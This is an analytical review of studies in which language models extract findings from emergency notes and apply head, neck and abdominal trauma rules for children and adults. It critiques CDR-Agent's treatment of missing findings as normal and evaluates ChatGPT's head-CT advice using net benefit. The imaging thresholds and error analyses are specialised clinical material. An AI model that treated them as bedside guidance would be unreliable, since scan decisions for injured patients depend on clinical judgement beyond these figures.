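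PECARN sets specific criteria for a "severe mechanism" rather than leaving it to judgement. It counts a car crash only if it involved an ejection, a rollover or another passenger's death. CATCH gives a motor vehicle crash as an example of a dangerous mechanism without those conditions. Cesur and colleagues used their own categories, which classed every motor vehicle collision as "high-energy" but a fall only if it was from more than 3 metres. That is about twice PECARN's threshold for older children and more than three times its threshold for those under two. A fall from 2 metres, which PECARN counts as severe at any age, fits none of their categories, because their "moderate" category includes falls from a height only up to 1 metre.

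A model asked "was the mechanism severe?" may therefore use the everyday meaning of "severe" or another rule's definition. It would be safer to have the model extract the facts, such as the height of the fall and whether the car rolled over, and let ordinary code apply the threshold. For the boy in the bunk bed, the model should record "height not stated", which would prompt the doctor to ask.

### How accurately models extract the findings

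The most direct evidence for injured children comes from Narang, Devisetti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation*. They used physicians' notes from 750 children's emergency visits, 300 to develop the prompts and 450 to compare the model with expert reviewers. Given instructions but no worked examples, the model extracted 27 findings and determined each child's risk category under four prediction rules.

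| Rule | Correct risk category | 95% confidence interval | Shown to be non-inferior to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury, under two | 91% | 85–96% | No |
| Head injury, older children | 97% | 94–100% | Yes |
| Neck injury | 95% | 91–98% | Yes |
| Abdominal injury | 98% | 97–100% | Yes |

"Non-inferior" here means that the data rule out the model scoring more than 7.5 percentage points below the experts. The model met this standard on both accuracy and sensitivity for three rules and 25 of the 27 findings. Sensitivity is more informative for a rare finding, because a model that always answers "absent" would have high accuracy but miss every case.

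The model failed the non-inferiority test only on the head rule for children under two. This does not prove that it is worse than the experts, because a model that is just as good can fail the test when the sample is small. The width of the confidence interval suggests that the group had roughly 100 children, which would mean the model put about nine in the wrong category. A plausible reason is that the items for this age group have more qualifications, such as the site of a haematoma and the length of unconsciousness.

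An accuracy of 91% does not show how dangerous the model's nine errors are, because that depends on whether it missed findings or reported ones that were absent. Suppose 48 of the 100 children have at least one PECARN finding, about the proportion in the 2024 validation of the rule. If all nine errors were missed children with findings, the model would have recognised 39 of the 48, or 81%. If all nine were children without findings, it would have recognised all 48 but sent nine others for needless observation or scans.

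The 7.5-point margin is also wide for a safety decision. In the earlier worked example, overlooking the deciding finding in 5% of injured patients raised missed injuries about sixfold, and this margin would allow a larger shortfall. Narang and colleagues, however, wanted a faster way to read old charts when researchers validate a rule, and for that purpose errors that match the experts' are a reasonable target. The study compared the model's answers with what the notes contained and did not test how many injuries a doctor would miss by following those answers.

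In a study by Schipper and colleagues, two emergency physicians extracted 16 findings from 236 reports with average accuracies of 96.1% and 95.1%, measured against the researchers' own labels. The model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, reached 91.0% with basic prompts and 92.9% with improved ones. The team chose it in early 2025, partly because it could run on a laptop without sending patient data elsewhere. Much stronger models now exist, so the physicians' results should stay relevant longer than the model's. They suggest that a careful human reader also gets about one answer in 20 wrong, or at least different from another careful reader's.

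Simper and colleagues (2026) studied only the PECARN head rule in *Safety and Diagnostic Accuracy of Large-Language Model Application of PECARN Head Injury Algorithm*. According to Cesur and colleagues, an LLM accurately applied the rule using information extracted from emergency department records, and its performance approached that of paediatric emergency physicians, which implies that the physicians were still somewhat better. Their description does not make clear whether the model or a person extracted the information. It also omits the number of high-risk children the model missed, which matters more for safety than overall accuracy.

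### A reference standard that the model helped to correct

Researchers score a model against a set of correct answers, called the reference standard. Narang and colleagues used the model to help produce theirs. It identified 34 errors by the human reviewers. These made up 20% of all corrections, which implies about 170 in total. The changes moved 11 of the 450 children (2.4%) to a different risk category. With this method, 72% fewer extractions needed a full physician review.

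For the abdominal rule, the model put only about 2% of children in the wrong category. If the reference standard were wrong for a similar share of children, it could not measure an error rate that low, and it would count some of the model's correct answers as mistakes.

But the method can also overstate the model's accuracy. If physicians mainly review the answers on which the model and the human reader disagree, they will rarely find an error that both made. Suppose the model and the reader each get 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and 20 of those errors are the same. They then disagree on 60 answers. Even if the physicians settle all 60 correctly, the 20 shared errors stay in the reference standard and count as correct. The model and the reader each score 97%, although their true accuracy is 95%.

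Shared errors inflate both scores equally, so the comparison between model and expert is still fair. It becomes unfair if the physicians can see the model's answer and favour it. Suppose they wrongly side with the model on 10 of the 30 answers that only the model got wrong. The model then scores 98% and the human reader 96%, though they are equally accurate. A model that was slightly worse than the experts could pass a non-inferiority test this way.

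The model and the first reader are most likely to make the same error where the note is misleading, as with an unusual abbreviation or an ambiguous sentence. To measure these shared errors, researchers could take a random sample of the answers on which the two agreed and ask other physicians to read the same notes without seeing those answers. This check matters most for findings that both marked absent, because a missed finding can lead clinicians to discharge a child who should stay.

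### Text that gives the diagnosis away

A clinical note contains much besides examination findings. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, had an LLM look for yes-or-no questions that predict traumatic brain injury from the notes of 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without. The first version had an area under the curve of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two of its five questions were whether the note mentioned the GCS at all, which reflects a doctor's writing habits, and whether the child had a brain bleed, which generally takes a scan to establish. Many of these children had come from other hospitals with the diagnosis already made.

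After the team removed children who already had a diagnosis or scan results, 304 of the 400 with brain injuries remained. Such information in the notes could also distort a test of extraction. A model given "transferred with skull fracture on CT" may report signs of a fracture that no doctor had found on examination, which would make the tool look better at identifying injured children than it could be before a scan. Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the history and examination part of the doctors' notes, and only triage and nursing notes that staff wrote before the scan.

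The team also applied PECARN to findings extracted from the same notes, and its area under the curve was 0.75. Extraction errors may partly explain the low score, but the comparison, like the Scandinavian one, also counts injuries that PECARN was not designed to find. The notes also differed between hospitals. Loss of consciousness was a strong predictor at the team's Oakland site, a trauma referral centre, but not at its Mission Bay site in San Francisco. An early version of the team's model scored 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay, so a hospital would be wise to test a tool on its own notes before relying on published results.

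### Why omissions are the dangerous error

In an older experiment, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries of 100 adult visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained invented information (hallucinations), and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Thirty-three percent were free of all three problems, compared with 10% of summaries by the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

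The inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care. The omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint, which trauma rules depend on. These figures probably overstate the problem for extraction today, because the models are old and a summary has to leave things out, whereas an extraction prompt can ask directly about each finding. They are still a reason to run a rule on the original note rather than on an AI-written summary.

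The errors in the summaries had low potential for harm, averaging 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more. Those scores apply to summaries that a clinician reads. Omitting "vomited once" may hardly matter in such a summary, but it can reverse the output of a decision rule.

PECARN clears a child only if every finding is absent, so if the model invents a finding, the worst result is an unnecessary scan. Often the child is only observed for a few hours, which is enough for many children with one risk factor, as Nathan Kuppermann, who co-wrote the 2024 validation, notes in *Robust Data Validate PECARN Rules*. The doctor can also see the invented finding on the screen and question it. If the model omits a finding, it can put an injured child in the group that goes home, and the doctor sees a list with no abnormal findings.

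A model that misses one PECARN finding can still avoid a false all-clear if it catches another. Suppose a model overlooks 5% of the findings in a note and its errors are independent. A child with one PECARN finding then has a 5% chance of a false all-clear. With two findings the chance is 0.05², or 0.25%, and with three it is about 0.01%. Real errors are probably less independent, since a hurried note can obscure several findings at once. The risk is still greatest for children with a single finding, so a test set made up mostly of severely injured children, who tend to have several, would make a tool look safer than it is.

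Invented findings have the opposite effect to omissions and can wrongly remove a child's all-clear. If the model reports an absent finding as present 2% of the time, a child with none of the six findings has an 11% chance (1 − 0.98⁶) of losing the all-clear. A developer can make the model more likely to answer "present", which reduces omissions but causes more false alarms. The resulting extra observation and scans increase with the number of items on the list.

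Many statistical prediction models tolerate errors better than a checklist such as PECARN, where one wrong answer can decide the result. The models combine many pieces of evidence, so one wrong answer may shift the estimate only slightly. Schipper and colleagues fed the extracted findings, along with vital signs and other data, into a program that estimates the chance of appendicitis. With the improved prompts, its area under the curve was 0.911, close to the 0.917 and 0.924 it achieved with the physicians' answers, although the test covered only 68 patients.

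A false all-clear will usually do no harm, because few of these children have a serious injury. Those with a single finding may be at especially low risk. In a large study that PECARN summarises, none of the children whose only finding was altered mental status needed neurosurgery. A tool could therefore overlook such findings for a long time before a child came to harm. A hospital would discover the fault much sooner by comparing a sample of the tool's answers with the original notes than by waiting for bad outcomes.

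## Running the rule when findings are missing

Emergency notes often omit findings that a rule needs, and a tool has to handle those gaps before it can give advice. How it handles them depends partly on how it applies the rule. An LLM can read the note and reason in text to a recommendation, or it can fill in only the rule's variables, and fixed code can compute the answer.

### Free-text reasoning or fixed code

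Studies of clinical calculation mostly favour code. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues (2025) that gave LLMs ready-made calculator tools. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents built on Meta's LLaMA and from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on OpenAI's GPT models. The tools also worked better than letting the model look up information or write its own code.

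Later results are similar. Zhong and colleagues' small model reached 86.7% with code but only 69.5% when it gave the answers directly. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained three small models to write code for the arithmetic, which raised the models' scores by 20 to 30 percentage points.

These comparisons often change several things at once. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of code by giving the model the same formula, correct values and whole note whether it wrote a program or did the arithmetic itself. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 90.5% with code and 83.5% without. For the 7-billion version the gap was only three points, which could be chance, and a Mistral model of similar size did worse with code. A hand-written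 library of 22 calculators was right in all 440 cases it covered. The team recommends a verified library where one exists, generated code where it does not, and no answer where neither is trustworthy.

Model-written code can produce a wrong answer even when the extracted values are right. This happened in 66 of the 146 cases that Zhong and colleagues' system got wrong, and the error was usually in the program that GPT-5.5 had written. One program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program converted the wrong steroid and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Jin and colleagues tested 100 of their machine-written calculators, which passed 91.6% of the unit tests. A bug in fixed code affects every patient who meets the same conditions, but a reviewer only has to correct it once. With only 15 trauma rules, writing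 and checking each by hand is feasible, and Xiang and colleagues transcribed theirs manually for CDR-Agent.

It is less clear that code helps with a rule like NEXUS, which involves no arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe argues that MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark behind most of these results, mainly tests formulas and sums. For *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLMs on 16 clinical scoring systems, using each model only on systems it had explained correctly. When the case description included every item the scoring system uses, the models were almost always right without any code.

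The models' accuracy fell when items were missing. They could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine", and the last was correct whenever the missing items could change the result. GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 11% of such cases, or 57% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 57% and 60%. Warning the models that mistakes would be disastrous made most of them more careful, but some then declined to answer cases that the available facts settled. A physician classified the 125 errors that the models made with step-by-step prompts and found that in 82% of them the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, usually that the finding was absent.

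### CDR-Agent's NEXUS code, line by line

Moving the decision into code does not prevent this error, and CDR-Agent's code makes it every time. The system's prompt tells the LLM to leave out any variable that it cannot determine from the note. The program stores what comes back as `record`, which may therefore have gaps. The published Python script for NEXUS begins:

`midline_tenderness = record.get('midline_tenderness', False)`

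The `get` function looks up a name and returns its value, or the second argument, here `False`, if the name is missing. If the LLM found nothing about neck tenderness, this line produces the same result as if a doctor had pressed along the spine and found no tenderness. The next four lines do the same for focal deficit, altered alertness, intoxication and distracting injury.

The script then sets `low_risk` to true if all five variables are false. It returns "Imaging not necessary" if `low_risk` is true and "Imaging recommended" otherwise. The output has a second slot, but both return lines leave it empty, so the output doesn't show whether a doctor ruled out a finding or the code filled it in.

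Here is an invented note to run through it:

> 34F, rear-ended at lights 2 h ago, neck pain since. GCS 15, sober. Power and sensation normal in all four limbs. No other injuries.

| Variable | What the LLM extracts | Value the code uses |
|---|---|---|
| Midline tenderness | Nothing | False |
| Focal deficit | False | False |
| Altered alertness | False | False |
| Intoxication | False | False |
| Distracting injury | False | False |

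The script returns "Imaging not necessary" for a woman with neck pain after a crash, although the note contains no examination of her neck. The LLM correctly left out the item it could not determine, but the default treated the missing item as a normal finding.

An empty record produces the same advice. If the LLM returned an empty list or misspelled all five variable names, the script would still run and clear the neck, unless another part of the program caught the problem. Xiang and colleagues designed CDR-Agent to show an error message and prompt the user to check manually when a script fails, but neither of these errors would make the script fail.

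They call the method "negative" imputation because it gives missing variables values that do not trigger a recommendation such as imaging. They use it to stop the LLM from assigning arbitrary values that could cause false positives. But the prompt already does this with an instruction to leave out anything the LLM cannot determine. The default is a separate decision about how the code should handle the missing variables.

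The convention is common in research. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports that MedCalc-Bench also treats an input as absent or normal if the note does not mention it. Zhong and colleagues' prompt allows an empty value for required fields but specifies "false for absent Boolean criteria", which a model could easily apply to findings that nobody recorded. Tuning a tool to score well on such a benchmark also trains it to assume that missing findings are normal.

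### Keeping "unknown" as a third value

The code could instead give each finding one of three values: present, absent or unknown. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a system that reasons this way. In its logic, an "or" statement is true if any part is true, false only if every part is false, and otherwise unknown (leaving aside contradictory evidence). NEXUS is an "or" statement with five parts, so the rule becomes:

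- if any finding is present, image the neck
- if the note documents all five as absent, do not image
- otherwise, examine the patient for the items that are missing, and name them

For the woman in the example, the output is now "examine for midline neck tenderness". If the doctor finds none, the woman can go without a scan; otherwise she gets one.

| What the note contains | Missing counts as absent | Missing counts as present | Three values |
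|---|---|---|---|
| One finding present, the rest missing | Image | Image | Image |
| All five documented absent | No imaging | No imaging | No imaging |
| Four absent, tenderness missing | No imaging | Image | Examine the neck |
| Nothing about any of the five | No imaging | Image | Examine for all five |

Five findings, each present, absent or missing, make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. No finding is present in 2⁵ = 32 of them. CDR-Agent's script clears the patient in all 32, even though 31 of them have at least one missing finding.

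The system in *Refining and Aligning* has a fourth value for findings with conflicting evidence, such as when a triage nurse records a tender neck and the doctor records a normal one. This value lets the system show the conflict to the doctor. With only three values, it would have to pick one entry or discard both.

"Unknown" can also mean several things. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (2026) separates unknown, negative, not measured, not documented and unavailable, and gives allergies as an example. "No allergies documented" may mean that nobody asked, which calls for a different action from a patient's report of having none. With a neck injury, the doctor may have felt the neck without recording the result, and a quick question is enough to find out. If nobody felt it, someone has to examine the patient. If the patient is unconscious, no examination can establish whether the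 neck hurts, but NEXUS already calls for imaging because reduced alertness is one of its criteria.

Three-valued code works only if the LLM reports missing findings as missing. The extraction prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) allows "yes", "no" and "not_documented", and forbids the model to answer "no" when the note does not address a finding. Vera Zúñiga also required the model to supply an exact quotation for every finding, and the code changed the finding to unknown if the quotation was not in the note.

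Even with that check, Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded an unmentioned input as "absent" about once in every 45 cases. A small Qwen model running on a laptop missed 17% of the documented negatives but labelled them unknown, so the only consequence was some extra questions.

### How often the default changes the answer

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, measured the effect of missing findings on 1,200 synthetic emergency notes. The notes covered six calculators, including the HEART score for chest pain, but no trauma rule. Each input had a 30% chance of being left out, and in half the cases the missing inputs could change the patient's risk category. A simulated clinician answered any questions.

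Treating missing inputs as normal put 8.5% of patients in a risk category that was too low. Prompting for missing inputs instead reduced this to 0.1%. For each patient, the code calculated the lowest and highest possible scores and requested only the missing inputs that could change the risk category. This reduced the number of questions per patient from 1.78 to 0.92, with accuracy unchanged at 99.4%.

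The rule puts more patients in the wrong category when the notes are less complete. In a further simulation with perfect extraction, treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category for 96% of patients when 10% of inputs were missing and 82% when 50% were missing.

Vera Zúñiga also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that decided when to ask questions, run the calculator or answer. It was 99.6% accurate and answered too early in 0.2% of cases. Newer models that can ask questions therefore seem much less prone to the error that Watanabe and colleagues found. The difference from fixed code grew when the simulated clinician sometimes did not know the answer or gave a wrong one. The agent then answered too early in 2.7% of cases, while the code that tracked unknowns never did.

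A tool that asks only about missing findings that could change the advice can skip fewer questions with NEXUS than with PECARN, which has a middle tier. With NEXUS, the tool can stop asking once one finding is present, but if none of the recorded findings is present, any missing one could change the advice, so the tool has to ask about all of them. With PECARN, if a six-year-old has vomited, the tool can skip headache, which is in the same middle tier as vomiting, but it still has to ask about signs of a skull-base fracture, because such a sign would move the child from "scan or observe" to "scan".

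Real notes can be very incomplete. Vera Zúñiga ran the extraction on 584 published case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to settle the category. The share was 13% for HEART and 90% for PERC, a rule that excludes a blood clot in the lung only if the patient meets all eight of its criteria. PERC is the closest of the group to NEXUS, but its 90% offers limited reassurance because a single abnormal finding is enough to settle a PERC result, and published case reports probably contain many such findings. Gaps matter most for patients with no abnormal finding on record, and these are the patients whom clinicians send home without a test when they follow a rule-out tool.

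### What it costs to assume the finding is present

Some researchers instead count missing findings as abnormal. In *Validation of the sensitivity of the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study (NEXUS)*, Mower, Gupta and colleagues (2017) tested an eight-item NEXUS rule for head CT on 11,770 patients. They did this for any item a doctor could not assess, such as whether a comatose patient had a clotting disorder, so that every low-risk result would rest on actual assessments. The rule flagged all 420 patients who needed neurosurgical intervention, and its specificity was 24.9%.

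Doctors in that study recorded each item as present, absent or impossible to assess, normally before the scan could go ahead. Their records therefore probably had far fewer gaps than ordinary notes, so the same default would cause more errors in a tool that reads free text.

If the tool counts missing items as present, it clears fewer patients under the neck criteria. As a rough estimate, suppose doctors document each of the five items in a share *d* of the patients who have none of them, independently of the other items. The tool then clears only *d*⁵ of these patients, which is 59% at 90% documentation and 33% at 80%.

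Kirchner reports that the criteria could have spared about 13% of patients an X-ray in the original NEXUS validation, so the default can lead to unnecessary imaging for at most that share of them. Of 1,000 such patients, about 126 could safely skip imaging, and at 90% documentation about 50 of them would get it anyway. The number is higher where doctors scan more freely. In *Factors Associated with Overutilization of Computed Tomography of the Cervical Spine*, 42% of the patients who had a neck CT met none of the NEXUS criteria. At the same level of documentation, the default would advise unnecessary scans for about 170 of every 1,000 patients in a group like this.

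Three-valued code detects the same gaps but prompts for an examination instead of a scan. It still needs a fallback for when nobody can supply the answer. Vera Zúñiga recommends assuming the highest risk still possible. With the unreliable simulated clinician, this put 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category.

### The case for assuming that missing means absent

Doctors may record abnormal findings much more reliably than normal ones. If so, a patient whose note doesn't mention neck tenderness usually doesn't have it. *Factors Associated with Overutilization*, a chart review of 889 adults who had a neck CT at four US emergency departments, relied on this argument to treat any undocumented NEXUS item as absent. Of the 376 patients who then met none of the criteria, two had fractures, both minor and needing no treatment.

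This is the best evidence for CDR-Agent's default, but it is limited because the reviewer also searched nursing notes, laboratory results and imaging. A detectable blood alcohol level counted as intoxication, and a broken thigh bone counted as a distracting injury even if no doctor had called it one. A tool that reads a single note is more likely to miss what the doctor left out.

The study also included few injuries, with fractures in about 20 of the patients who had at least one criterion. Even if all of them were serious, missing none out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%. The study aimed to identify factors associated with unnecessary neck scans, so a wrong assumption would slightly distort a statistic. In a bedside tool, the same assumption can lead a clinician to send home a patient with a broken neck.

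### CDR-Agent's results on complete and incomplete notes

Xiang and colleagues compared CDR-Agent's advice with that of the plain GPT-4o prompt on both of their datasets. Findings are often missing from the notes in CDR-Bench but never from the synthetic notes.

| Notes | System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Plain GPT-4o prompt | 0.818 | 0.708 |
| Synthetic | CDR-Agent with GPT-4o | 0.983 | 0.687 |
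| Synthetic | CDR-Agent with GPT-4 | 0.966 | 0.711 |
| CDR-Bench | Plain GPT-4o prompt | 0.936 | 0.652 |
| CDR-Bench | CDR-Agent with GPT-4o | 0.683 | 0.983 |
| CDR-Bench | CDR-Agent with GPT-4 | 0.786 | 1.000 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that CDR-Agent was better than the plain prompt at both avoiding needless imaging and catching positive cases. With GPT-4o, however, it was better at only one of these in each dataset. On the synthetic notes, it missed far fewer children with injuries, but its specificity was slightly lower. On CDR-Bench, it gave far fewer false alarms but missed 32% of the positive cases, about five times as many as the plain prompt.

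A tool that assumes missing findings are absent should produce this pattern. It does well on complete notes, where the assumption is never applied, but recommends imaging less often on incomplete ones, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The sensitivity of 0.983 is therefore weak evidence of how the tool would perform on ordinary emergency notes.

The two datasets also define a positive case differently. In the synthetic notes, it is a child diagnosed with a brain or abdominal injury. CDR-Bench has no such diagnoses, so GPT-4o read each note and inferred whether the patient had received the relevant imaging. Doctors order many unnecessary scans, and a tool that correctly advised against one would be scored as missing a case. The 0.683 therefore measures agreement with past imaging, and the share of injuries that CDR-Agent would miss could be lower or higher than this figure suggests.

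This definition may also favour the plain prompt. A note about a patient who had a scan often mentions it, and an LLM that reads "CT neck normal" may recommend a neck CT for that reason. CDR-Agent's code, by contrast, receives only the findings on the rule's list. GPT-4o was the model in both systems and also judged the outcome, so a misreading could appear in both the advice and the label.

The scores cover only rules that the system selected correctly. The two systems selected different rules, so their scores may come from partly different patients. If CDR-Agent found 60% of the applicable rules, which is close to its F1 score on CDR-Bench, and the rules it missed were typical, it would recommend about 41% of the imaging that patients received (0.60 × 0.683).

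### Do sparse notes explain the low sensitivity?

Xiang and colleagues attribute the 0.683 to notes that contained too little information for a confident imaging recommendation. They call this behaviour conservative and warn against reading it as a failure to identify injured patients. In practice, they say, clinicians could supply the missing values, but they left this step out because the evaluation was automated.

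The figure does not measure missed injuries, but "conservative" is a misleading word for the behaviour. A cautious doctor does not clear a neck without the information needed to do so, whereas CDR-Agent's script returns "Imaging not necessary" when that information is missing.

Sparse notes also cannot explain all the missed cases. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-4o, sensitivity on CDR-Bench rose from 0.683 to 0.786 and specificity reached 1.000. The notes, rules and defaults were the same, so the gain most likely came from better extraction. If so, about a third of the cases that GPT-4o missed (0.103 of 0.317) could have been caught from the existing notes. The rest could be due to missing information, findings that both models overlooked or scans that the rule would not have recommended.

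The claim that clinicians would fill the gaps is plausible, and Vera Zúñiga's simulation supports it for other calculators. But clinicians can do this only if the tool shows them what is missing, and the published script does not. Since the LLM already leaves out findings it cannot determine, a few lines of code could compare its list with the five required findings and display any that are missing.

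Xiang and colleagues did not test a version that prompts for missing findings. They could measure the harm from the default by deleting findings from the existing 400 synthetic notes and running the system again. The children's diagnoses are on record, so each change from a scan to no scan for an injured child would count as an injury missed because of the deleted findings.

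## Asking a model directly whether to scan a head injury

A tool can also work without a decision rule. Researchers give a general-purpose model the patient's findings and ask whether to order a head CT, and the model relies on what it learned in training. A checklist ignores any finding that isn't on it. PECARN, for example, would have ignored the palpable skull fracture of the 25-month-old girl in the Scandinavian cohort. A model that takes account of every finding might avoid that mistake, but nobody can look up in advance which findings will lead it to advise a scan.

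In an early test in April 2024, Yigit, Kaynak and colleagues gave GPT-4 summaries of 17 published case reports and asked, "What do you think about this case?" (*AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, 2025). Four emergency specialists, who did not know that a model had written the answers, found critical errors (those that could lead to serious harm or death) in five answers. In one case, a toddler gradually lost the use of an arm after a fall of half a metre, and GPT-4 suggested a fracture, a dislocation or a nerve injury, but not a stroke. Case reports tend to describe unusual patients and the model is old, so the error rate is a poor guide to ordinary emergency work today. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and real patients, and asked for a yes or no answer.

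### Advice for 819 children

Cesur and colleagues used the records of children under 18 who had a head CT at a university hospital in Türkiye after blunt head trauma. In January and February 2026, they entered each child's findings into a separate ChatGPT 5.2 chat. The findings included age, mechanism of injury, GCS, vomiting, headache, loss of consciousness, seizures, neurological deficits and signs of a skull fracture. Unlike Simper and colleagues, whose model applied PECARN, they did not tell ChatGPT to follow a particular rule. It could answer only "CT recommended" or "CT not recommended", with no explanation.

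The team then compared the answers with what had happened to the children. Of the 819, 143 (17.5%) had a bad outcome, which meant surgery, intensive care, intubation, lasting neurological damage or death. For context, the team also worked out each child's PECARN category from the same records and counted both "scan" and "scan or observe" as positive. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

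| | ChatGPT 5.2 | PECARN |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, flagged | 130 | 132 |
| Bad outcome, missed | 13 | 11 |
| No bad outcome, flagged | 400 | 557 |
| No bad outcome, spared a scan | 276 | 119 |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | 40.8% | 17.6% |

The difference in sensitivity is only two children and could easily be due to chance, but the difference in specificity is too large to be. Of the 676 children without a bad outcome, ChatGPT would have spared 276 a scan, more than twice as many as PECARN.

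However, the comparison puts PECARN at a disadvantage, because many of its 557 false positives were probably in its middle tier, where the doctor can watch the child instead of scanning. Cesur and colleagues do not report how many. ChatGPT's 400 false positives were all recommendations to scan, because the prompt did not offer observation as an option.

Some of ChatGPT's advantage came from children who had vomited. PECARN puts any child aged two or over who has vomited in at least the middle risk tier. ChatGPT advised no scan for 109 of the 380 children who had vomited. Of those 109, 104 did well and five had a bad outcome.

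### The 13 children with bad outcomes

Of the 13 children whom ChatGPT missed, eight had emergency surgery, eight needed intubation in the emergency department and two died. PECARN did somewhat better on the most serious outcomes. It flagged all 13 children who died, and the study's odds ratio for surgery implies that it missed six of the 83 who had emergency surgery.

Several of the 13 children had findings that would alarm most doctors. Three had a GCS below 14, three had a neurological deficit and two had a depressed skull fracture that the doctor could feel. One had suffered a seizure and one had lost consciousness. Some may have had more than one of these signs.

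ChatGPT usually did recommend a scan when such a sign was present. It did so for 33 of the 36 children with a neurological deficit, 27 of the 29 with a palpable depressed fracture, 26 of the 27 with a seizure and 35 of the 36 who had lost consciousness. But the study's tables show that all the children with these signs for whom it did not recommend a scan had bad outcomes. A rule that changed "no scan" to "scan" whenever one of these four signs was present would therefore have identified at least three of the 13 children, and up to seven if no child had two of the signs, without adding any scans for children who did well.

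A stated rule treats such findings the same way every time. PECARN applies only to children with a GCS of 14 or 15, so a program that checked this would report that it could not clear a child with a lower score. A program that skipped the check would presumably still count the lower score as altered mental status and advise a scan. The advice for a palpable skull fracture depends on the rule, because PECARN lists it only for children under two, while the Canadian CT Head Rule lists a suspected depressed fracture for adults. Neither version of PECARN lists seizures or neurological deficits.

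A stated rule would have flagged some of these children, but not necessarily all of them. A doctor can also read the rule, see that it omits seizures, and order a scan anyway. Because the prompt in this study forbade explanations, nobody can tell why ChatGPT advised against scanning a child with a depressed fracture, or which other children it would get wrong for the same reason.

PECARN itself missed a suspiciously high number of children in the Turkish study, where 11 of the 130 it cleared had a bad outcome. In the 2024 validation, *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, the head rules cleared 8,957 children, of whom only two had an important brain injury.

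The Turkish study left out 647 children because they had no CT, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Even if PECARN would have cleared all 647 and they all did well, 11 of 777 cleared children (1.4%) would have had a bad outcome, over 60 times the rate in the validation. The two studies counted somewhat different outcomes, but that difference does not easily explain the six operations. Perhaps the records omitted some findings, or the team's categories for the mechanism of injury put children in the wrong PECARN tier. If the records were incomplete, ChatGPT also received incomplete information, and some of its 13 misses may have been unavoidable.

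### How many scans is a missed injury worth?

ChatGPT missed two more children than PECARN and spared 157 more a scan. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a missed injury is than an unnecessary scan. Net benefit is a measure that makes this judgement explicit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

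net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Prevalence is the share of patients with the injury or, here, the bad outcome. The weight *w* is the harm of an unnecessary scan as a fraction of the harm of a miss. It depends on the threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which the doctor would order a scan:

*w* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 5%, *w* is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. As Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, explain, a doctor with this threshold considers a miss 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. For ChatGPT, the calculation is:

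0.909 × 0.175 − 0.592 × 0.825 × 1/19 = 0.133

ChatGPT's net benefit of 0.133 is equivalent to finding 133 injured children in every 1,000 with no unnecessary scans. PECARN's is 0.125. Vickers and colleagues stress that a tool also has to beat the policies of treating everyone and treating no one. Scanning no one always has a net benefit of zero, and scanning all 819 children has a net benefit of 0.131. At this threshold, ChatGPT is slightly better than scanning everyone and PECARN is slightly worse.

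The same result can be expressed in scans. Compared with scanning everyone, ChatGPT spares 276 children an unnecessary scan but misses 13 who needed one. If each miss counts as 19 unnecessary scans, the 13 misses count as 247, which leaves a net gain of 29 scans among 819 children. Two more misses would have eliminated that gain. PECARN spares 119 children an unnecessary scan, but its 11 misses count as 209, a net loss of 90.

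ChatGPT's small advantage over scanning everyone also depends on the choice of a 5% threshold. Its advice spared about 21 scans for every miss (276/13). Scanning every child in this group is therefore better at any threshold below about 4.5%, where a miss is considered worse than 21 unnecessary scans. At a 2% threshold, a miss counts as much as 49 unnecessary scans, and ChatGPT's advice is worse than scanning everyone by the equivalent of 361 scans.

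A threshold below 4.5% seems reasonable for a head injury. If one in 960 head scans of children leads to a solid cancer, as estimated, 21 scans carry about a 2% chance of causing one. Many doctors and parents would accept that to avoid missing a child who needs brain surgery. Doctors who follow PECARN already act at lower risks. About 1.9% of the children the rule flagged in the 2024 validation had an important brain injury, based on the group sizes NICHD gives, although the rule allows observation instead of a scan for many flagged children. Observation also makes a miss less harmful than the calculation assumes, because a doctor watching the child may still order a scan in time.

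Cesur and colleagues report that their model had a higher net benefit than scanning everyone or no one across a range of thresholds. Net benefit was highest for a statistical model that combined ChatGPT's yes-or-no answer with the child's clinical findings, and lower for ChatGPT's answer alone. The good calibration they report (predicted risks matched actual rates) also applies to the combined model, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't include a predicted risk to check.

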